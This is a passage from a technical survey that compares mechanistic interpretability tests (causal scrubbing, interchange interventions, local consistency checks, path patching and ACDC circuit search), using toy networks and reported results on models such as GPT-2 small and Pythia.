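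Suppose a class of inputs produces two-dimensional activations that fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The base has the activation (0, 1) and the source has (1, 0). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. If the natural activations form a convex region (one without holes or dents), some swap of coordinates will produce a point outside it unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

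To see how common this is in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods on language models, including Boundless DAS. They measured how far the altered activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even where the intervention changed the model's behaviour as intended. They don't take this as proof that earlier results were wrong.

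Their paper distinguishes harmless from "pernicious" divergence. A change is harmless to a claim about a layer's overall effect if nothing later in the network responds to it. For example, if a later layer uses only the sign of a number, replacing 2 with 9 makes no difference, even if 9 never occurs together with the rest of the activation. The same change could still be harmful to a claim about what an individual weight does.

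Pernicious divergence activates a pathway that is normally silent. In one of the paper's examples, the answer depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on ordinary inputs, so the first two terms cancel. Only h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. Now let the base activation be (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1):

| Activation | y | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | positive |
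| Source (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 | negative |
| Base with h₂ from the source, (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 | negative |
| Source with h₂ from the base, (3, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | positive |

A researcher who believes that h₂ determines the sign sees the sign flip as predicted in both directions, even though h₂ has no net effect when the network runs normally. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks. However, Makelov and colleagues note that their dormant pathways can also be described as two subspaces whose effects cancel until a swap changes only one of them.

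A swap can also have a side effect that shows up only in some contexts. In another example, an intervention correctly changes the answer from B to A but also switches on a unit that is off for all the natural activations in the example. This unit adds 0.5 to the score of a third answer, C. Without the intervention, C never wins when the context signal is below 1. With the intervention, the model still answers A at a signal of 0.7 but answers C at 0.8. An experimenter who tests only at 0.7 would miss this side effect, and nobody can test every context.

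As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment with a penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In the month task, for instance, swapping October into a question about two months after April should produce an activation close to the usual one for two months after October. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the IIA.

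In an artificial task with ten classes, the researchers trained one alignment on the predicted outputs alone and another on the penalty alone. The earth mover's distance was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second, but their IIAs, 99.7% and 99.9%, were too close to reveal the difference. The second kind of alignment worked better on classes outside its training data, and across the researchers' runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes.

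Keeping activations close to natural ones lowers the risk of activating a silent pathway but doesn't rule it out, and the paper offers no general way to tell which divergences are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), a follow-up, gives two reasons why this is difficult. First, nobody knows which swaps in a real network succeeded for the right reason, so a detector can't be checked against known cases. Second, distance from the natural activations, the obvious warning sign, responds to both harmless and harmful changes.

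The toy network with three hidden units shows that distance from the natural activations can be misleading. Its natural activations all have the form (x, 0, x). Swapping the value of h₃ from the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 away from the nearest natural activation. Swapping the disconnected unit h₁ instead gives (5, 0, 1), which is also 2.8 away, and leaves the output unchanged. Swapping along the halfway direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.4 away. An experimenter who chose the alignment with the smallest distance would pick this last one, which works through the dormant unit.

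## Hypotheses on which the two methods disagree

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions often give the same result, but some hypotheses pass one test and fail the other. In the simplest case, two components use the output of an earlier component in different ways.

### One component, two bits

Let the input be two random bits. Component B passes both on. D reads the first bit from B, C reads the second, and the network outputs the XOR of the two bits.

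A researcher who has studied only D claims that B represents the first bit. To test this as a claim about the node, the experimenter replaces B's activation with one from any source input that has the same first bit. To test it as a claim about paths, the experimenter gives D and C separate copies of B, and preserves the first bit in D's copy and the second bit in C's. Here are both tests on the base input (1, 0):

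| Source of B's activation | D reads | C reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) for the whole node | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) for D's copy, (0, 0) for C's copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the node-level test, C reads a random bit, so the output is right only 50% of the time, compared with 100% in the path-level test.

An interchange intervention leads to the same conclusion about the node-level claim. Suppose the interpretation gets the first bit from B′ and the second from somewhere else. After a swap at B, it predicts the XOR of the source's first bit and the base's second bit. The network takes both bits from the source, so its output matches the prediction only when the second bits are the same, as they are in 8 of the 16 input pairs.

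The researcher can repair the node-level claim in two ways. One is to say that B represents both bits, and the interpretation then predicts the output correctly for all 16 pairs. The other is to split B into two subspaces and match the first bit to one of them. This works even if B stores the sum and difference of the bits, because a rotation recovers each bit. The XOR network therefore shows that a node-level claim has to cover all the information that later components use from a node, while a path-level claim can be about just one of those components. It doesn't show that node-level claims are inadequate.

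### When both readers use the same bit

Splitting B works because C and D need different information. If they use the same information, there is nothing to split.

Suppose the input is a bit b and a mode m, and B passes on only b. D copies b. C outputs 1 only if b and m are both 1. The network again outputs the XOR of C and D, which is 1 exactly when b is 1 and m is 0. A researcher claims that C outputs m regardless of b, and that the network outputs 1 when D is 1 and C is 0.

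This interpretation gives the right answer on all four inputs. It also correctly predicts the result of every swap at B, because C and D always receive the same new bit. But C does use b, which causal scrubbing reveals by giving C a random b while leaving D's b unchanged. When m is 1, the output is wrong half the time, so accuracy falls to 75%.

Swapping a node elsewhere in the network can also reveal the error. If the base input has b = 0 and m = 1, taking D's value from an input where b = 1 makes the network output 1, while the interpretation predicts 0. This swap reveals the error because D lies on only one of the two routes from B. In a transformer, a head's output often goes straight into the final sum, so there may be no node like D to swap unless the researcher adds one to the graph.

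### Copying the input forward

Causal scrubbing is more lenient than node-based interchange interventions towards an interpretation in which every node holds the whole input. Two different inputs never have the same value at any node, so the hypothesis permits no swaps. For any network, if the interpretation includes all the nodes and edges, the scrubbed network is the same as the original, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

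An interchange intervention also requires the interpretation to compute an output. Consider an interpretation of the XOR network in which B′, C′ and D′ each hold both bits, and the output is the XOR of the two bits in D′. Swapping D's value from a run on the source input (0, 1) into a run on the base input (1, 0) makes the network combine the source's first bit, 0, with the base's second bit, 0, and output 0. The interpretation predicts 1, the XOR of the source's two bits. Over all pairs of inputs, the IIA at D is 50%.

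A copying interpretation can still pass in some cases. It would predict every swap correctly if its last step took the first bit from D′ and the second from C′, but that step would then describe how the network combines the bits. A copying interpretation would also pass if the network were a plain chain of nodes, because swapping any node in a chain replaces everything the output depends on, so both graphs give the answer for the source input.

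One could defend causal scrubbing by saying that the copying hypothesis is uninformative rather than false, since it amounts only to the claim that any information might matter anywhere. Redwood's entropy measure would identify it because its swaps add no randomness. The tree and the recursion would also allow researchers to extend causal scrubbing to swaps that change the interpretation's values, and compare the network's output with the predicted one.

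### Differences in scoring and cost

An interchange intervention tests whether the interpretation predicts the network's new output, so both graphs must produce the same kind of output. Causal scrubbing tests whether the network's output is preserved, so the interpretation can output True or False even if the network outputs a loss.

Errors can cancel in a scrubbed average but not in IIA, which scores each run separately. The hypothesis that the earlier network returns the second bit passed causal scrubbing, although the network returns the first. Its IIA would be 50% even without any swaps, since the two bits agree on half of the inputs. This difference comes from the scoring, not from the choice between paths and nodes. An experimenter could score a scrubbed run input by input, or average the outputs of interchange interventions.

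The two methods can also be slow for different reasons. A single scrubbed run can take exponential time. One interchange intervention takes little more time than a few ordinary runs, but an interpretation with ten variables has 1,023 different sets of variables to swap, each with many possible sources. It is unclear how many errors would be missed by testing only a sample of these.

Small errors can grow in both tests. Suppose a network doubles a number and keeps only the fractional part, 20 times in a row, and the interpretation does the same but rounds to seven decimal places. An error of 0.0000001 at the start grows to about 0.1 by the end, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both tests would give this interpretation a poor score, although it describes each step almost perfectly.

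### Stricter or more expressive?

Some researchers think treeification is what makes causal scrubbing stricter than other tests. Others think it mainly makes the method more expressive, because it lets researchers claim that a head matters to one later head but not to the rest. The XOR network supports the second view, since treeification lets researchers state a true claim that they couldn't express in the node-level test. But treeification can also make the test of a given hypothesis harder to pass.

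An example uses the earlier four-node graph, in which P feeds Q and R, Q feeds R and S, and R feeds S. The input is an answer bit and a tag bit, and Q passes both on. R passes on the answer bit from Q and two tags, one directly from P and one that came through Q. S normally outputs 1 if it gets an answer bit of 1 from both Q and R. It gives the opposite output if the tag it gets directly from Q matches the tag R got from P but differs from the tag R got from Q.

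In an ordinary run all three tags are the same, so the exception never applies. The hypothesis is that Q and R represent the answer bit and that the tags don't matter. Swapping Q changes both tags that pass through Q, so they still match each other. Swapping R brings in two tags from a single source, so they match too. No combination of swaps triggers the exception, so the IIA is 100%. Causal scrubbing draws all three tags independently and triggers the exception in a quarter of runs, so the accuracy is 75%.

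It's debatable whether this counts against the hypothesis, because the network never gets into that state by itself. The example does show that treeification can make a test stricter as well as more expressive.

Treeification also loses information about which components are shared. If one component feeds both C and D, the tree is the same as if two identical components fed them separately, so causal scrubbing can't distinguish the two networks. This matters when the hypothesis is that several outputs depend on one shared variable. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a network's predictions for several security cameras all come from a single internal variable for whether a diamond is still in its case. Swapping one node and checking whether every prediction changes tests this directly.

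### Checking one step at a time

A third approach, called a locally consistent abstraction, checks each step of the interpretation separately. It uses an explicit translation τ from activations to the interpretation's values, which the researcher usually has to learn. For every node X of the interpretation, the condition is:

f_X(τ(parents)) = τ(g_X(parents))

Here g_X is the function the matching network node computes, and f_X is the function the interpretation gives for X. In other words, translating a node's inputs and then applying f_X must give the same result as applying g_X and then translating the output. τ must leave the network's final output unchanged, because otherwise it could map every answer to the same one.

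The interpretation that rounds to seven decimal places does well in this test because errors can't build up much. Twenty errors of about 0.0000001 add up to only 0.000002. The test also catches invented parts that never affect the output, such as the variable T that a researcher matched to a neuron with constant activation.

A test that only checks ordinary runs can accept an interpretation that omits part of the network. Suppose a network computes the same number in two identical circuits and averages the results, but the interpretation includes only one of them. In ordinary runs, the included circuit's value always equals the output, so the test accepts the interpretation. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both reject it. If each circuit computes 4 on the base input and 10 on the source input, swapping the source value into the included circuit makes the network output 7, while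 the interpretation predicts 10. Causal scrubbing would instead resample the omitted circuit, which also changes the output from 4 to 7.

Whether this is right depends on what the explanation is for. One circuit is enough to work out what the network does on ordinary inputs, but not what it would do if someone damaged or edited that circuit.

### Scrubbing as a three-variable ablation

Causal scrubbing starts from an interpretation with many variables, but Geiger and colleagues classify it as a form of ablation because the experimenter never intervenes on the interpretation. Causal abstraction requires pairs of matching interventions, one in each graph, and causal scrubbing doesn't provide any.

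They therefore describe it with a much simpler causal model with only three variables: the input, the output and a switch Z. When Z is 0, the output is the network's normal output. When Z is 1, the experimenter has scrubbed the network, and the output should still show the behaviour under study. In this model, a successful test means that the behaviour persists when Z changes from 0 to 1, a statement that includes none of the interpretation's own variables.

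This is formally correct but understates the interpretation's role. The interpretation determines which swaps happen when the switch is flipped, so a wrong interpretation often makes the behaviour fail, as in the test with four digits. A good score is therefore evidence that the interpretation groups inputs correctly at each node. It isn't evidence about what would happen if a node's value changed, because causal scrubbing never makes such a change.

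### Path patching

Path patching tests which paths matter without specifying what they carry. In the general version by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a hypothesis is just a set of important paths. The experimenter feeds the base input to these paths and one other input to the rest, and the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is right. Each run needs only two inputs because there are no equivalence classes to match.

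The score compares the change in the output with the change that would result from replacing the input on every path:

proportion explained = (1 − unexplained effect / total effect) × 100%

In the toy network with layers f₀ and f₁, suppose the hypothesis is that f₁ doesn't use what f₀ adds. With 1 as the base input and 2 as the other input, patching only the path from f₀ to f₁ changes the output from 33 to 53, so the unexplained effect is 20. Replacing the input on every path changes the output from 33 to 66, a total effect of 33. The hypothesis explains 1 − 20/33, or 39%, of the total effect. In a real experiment, both effects are averages over many pairs of inputs. Researchers measure the size of each change before averaging, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

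Path patching can handle the XOR network if the researcher gives each bit its own input node. The important paths then run from the first bit through B to D and from the second bit through B to C. Randomising the other two paths leaves the output unchanged. This works because each path carries a separate part of the input. But to test whether a node represents "the first number exceeds 3", the experimenter would need source inputs that share this property, a constraint that causal scrubbing adds.

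Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching on a two-layer model whose induction heads are also numbered 1.5 and 1.6. The simple account of induction explained 28.2%. Letting the induction heads use what the first layer does with nearby tokens raised this to 48.6%, and including the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%. (The text and the error measure differ from those in Redwood's test of induction, so the percentages aren't comparable.)

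The researchers then looked at individual tokens to see what was missing from the hypothesis. They found that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which makes tokens that have already appeared more likely, even where the preceding token doesn't match. The hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on the less common tokens that repeat earlier ones. Adding paths for parroting raised the overall figure to 73.5%.

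Path patching tests whether the listed paths are sufficient, so it can accept an incomplete list. If five identical components take a majority vote, a hypothesis that lists only three of them explains 100%, because the other two can't outvote them. Causal scrubbing would accept this hypothesis too. An interchange intervention can reject it, because swapping two of the three listed components flips the vote in the interpretation but not in the network.

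The original version of path patching, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, uses only node swaps. The experimenter runs the network on the base input, setting one head, the sender, to its source value and freezing all other heads at their base values. They record what a later component, the receiver, would compute, then write that value into a fresh base run. In the toy network, with f₀ as the sender and f₁ as the receiver, this gives 53, the same result as the tree. Geiger and colleagues treat the procedure as a recursive interchange intervention, so one can test a path within the node-based framework.

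### Searching over edges

ACDC, the automatic search mentioned earlier, works with edges. It begins with the whole graph and moves from the output back towards the input. At each node, it replaces the value on one incoming edge at a time with the value from a corrupted input, on which the behaviour doesn't occur. It then computes the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities have changed. If the divergence increases by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

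*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges for the task of completing a sentence with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the search was less reliable on other tasks. Its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted inputs, and in one case on the order in which it tried a node's incoming edges.

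A list of edges is more specific than a list of nodes but less specific than a list of paths. In the XOR network, four edges matter: one from each bit to B, one from B to C and one from B to D. Removing any of them makes the output wrong half the time, so ACDC would keep all four. That list would be correct, but it wouldn't show that D needs only the first bit. The four edges form four paths through B, and only two of those paths matter.

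### How the choice of nodes or edges affects the score

Researchers have often described a circuit by its edges but tested it by its nodes. For example, the name circuit in GPT-2 small was described by specific connections between heads, but its score of 87% came from replacing whole heads.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the scores rose substantially when the experimenter instead replaced every edge outside the circuit. With the token positions that the circuit's discoverers had specified, the median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. The edge-level test removes more of the network than the node-level test, so the extra edges it removes must, on balance, have reduced the model's preference for the right name. The researchers find this concerning because the edge-level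 test with specific positions best matches the original hypothesis.

Scores were also lower with resampling than with mean activations, and lower when the experimenter made replacements at every token position. The order of averaging made a large difference too. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 73%, but averaging the two separate percentages, 50% and 1,000%, gives 525%. The real data contained outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

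Such results make it unclear whether there is a single correct circuit to find. The researchers examined this question in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew its algorithm. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Three search methods that use resampling seemed to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but recovered the resampling circuit perfectly. The researchers conclude that defining a circuit requires specifying the ablation as well as the set of prompts.

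More recent work found the opposite gap between nodes and edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, varying how common the tokens were. They then tested the edges shared by the circuits for all the frequency conditions. Keeping only these edges gave accuracies between 12% and 62%, while keeping every outgoing edge of the components involved gave between 51% and 99%. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

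The two results are compatible because the additional edges can help or hurt. In the copying task, they carried useful information that the listed edges lacked, while in the name task they lowered the correct answer's score. A node-level score can therefore be too high or too low when the claim is about edges.

Makou and colleagues also found that repeated ACDC searches selected different edges. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three searches under the same conditions, yet the circuits performed about equally well on each other's test data. Interchange interventions gave much more uniform results. When the researchers swapped residual stream activations between prompts with common and rare tokens, the IIA was at least 94% in the four larger models. This is good evidence that the models represent the copied token in the same way in both cases, but weaker evidence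 that they find it in the same way, because an activation that already contains the answer would pass the test regardless of which path produced it.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that in Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for different tasks overlap much more in their nodes than in their edges. The type of replacement also matters. *Circuit Condensation* evaluated circuits for completing a Python function's documentation by taking the removed edges' values from a corrupted prompt. With mean activations instead, accuracy was 0% for circuits in two of the models and 92% for one in a third.

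### Verdicts by type of hypothesis

These verdicts assume that the experimenter tries every permitted swap, including swaps of several variables at once. The local check uses activations from ordinary runs.

| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local check |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR: B represents only the first bit | fails | fails | fails |
| XOR: B represents both bits | passes | passes | passes |
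| XOR: D needs B's first bit and C needs its second | passes if B is copied | passes if B is copied or split | passes if B is copied or split |
| C ignores b, although it uses it | fails | passes at B, fails at C and D | fails |
| Tags don't matter, although an unusual mixture changes the output | fails | passes | passes |
| XOR: every node holds the whole input | passes | fails unless the last step picks the right bits | fails |
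| Only three of five identical voters matter | passes | fails | passes |
| Only one of two averaged circuits matters | fails | fails | passes |
| An invented part has no effect on the output | passes | passes | fails |
| The network returns the second bit, although it returns the first | passes if errors cancel in the average | fails | fails |
| The interpretation's final answers are all reversed | passes | fails | fails |
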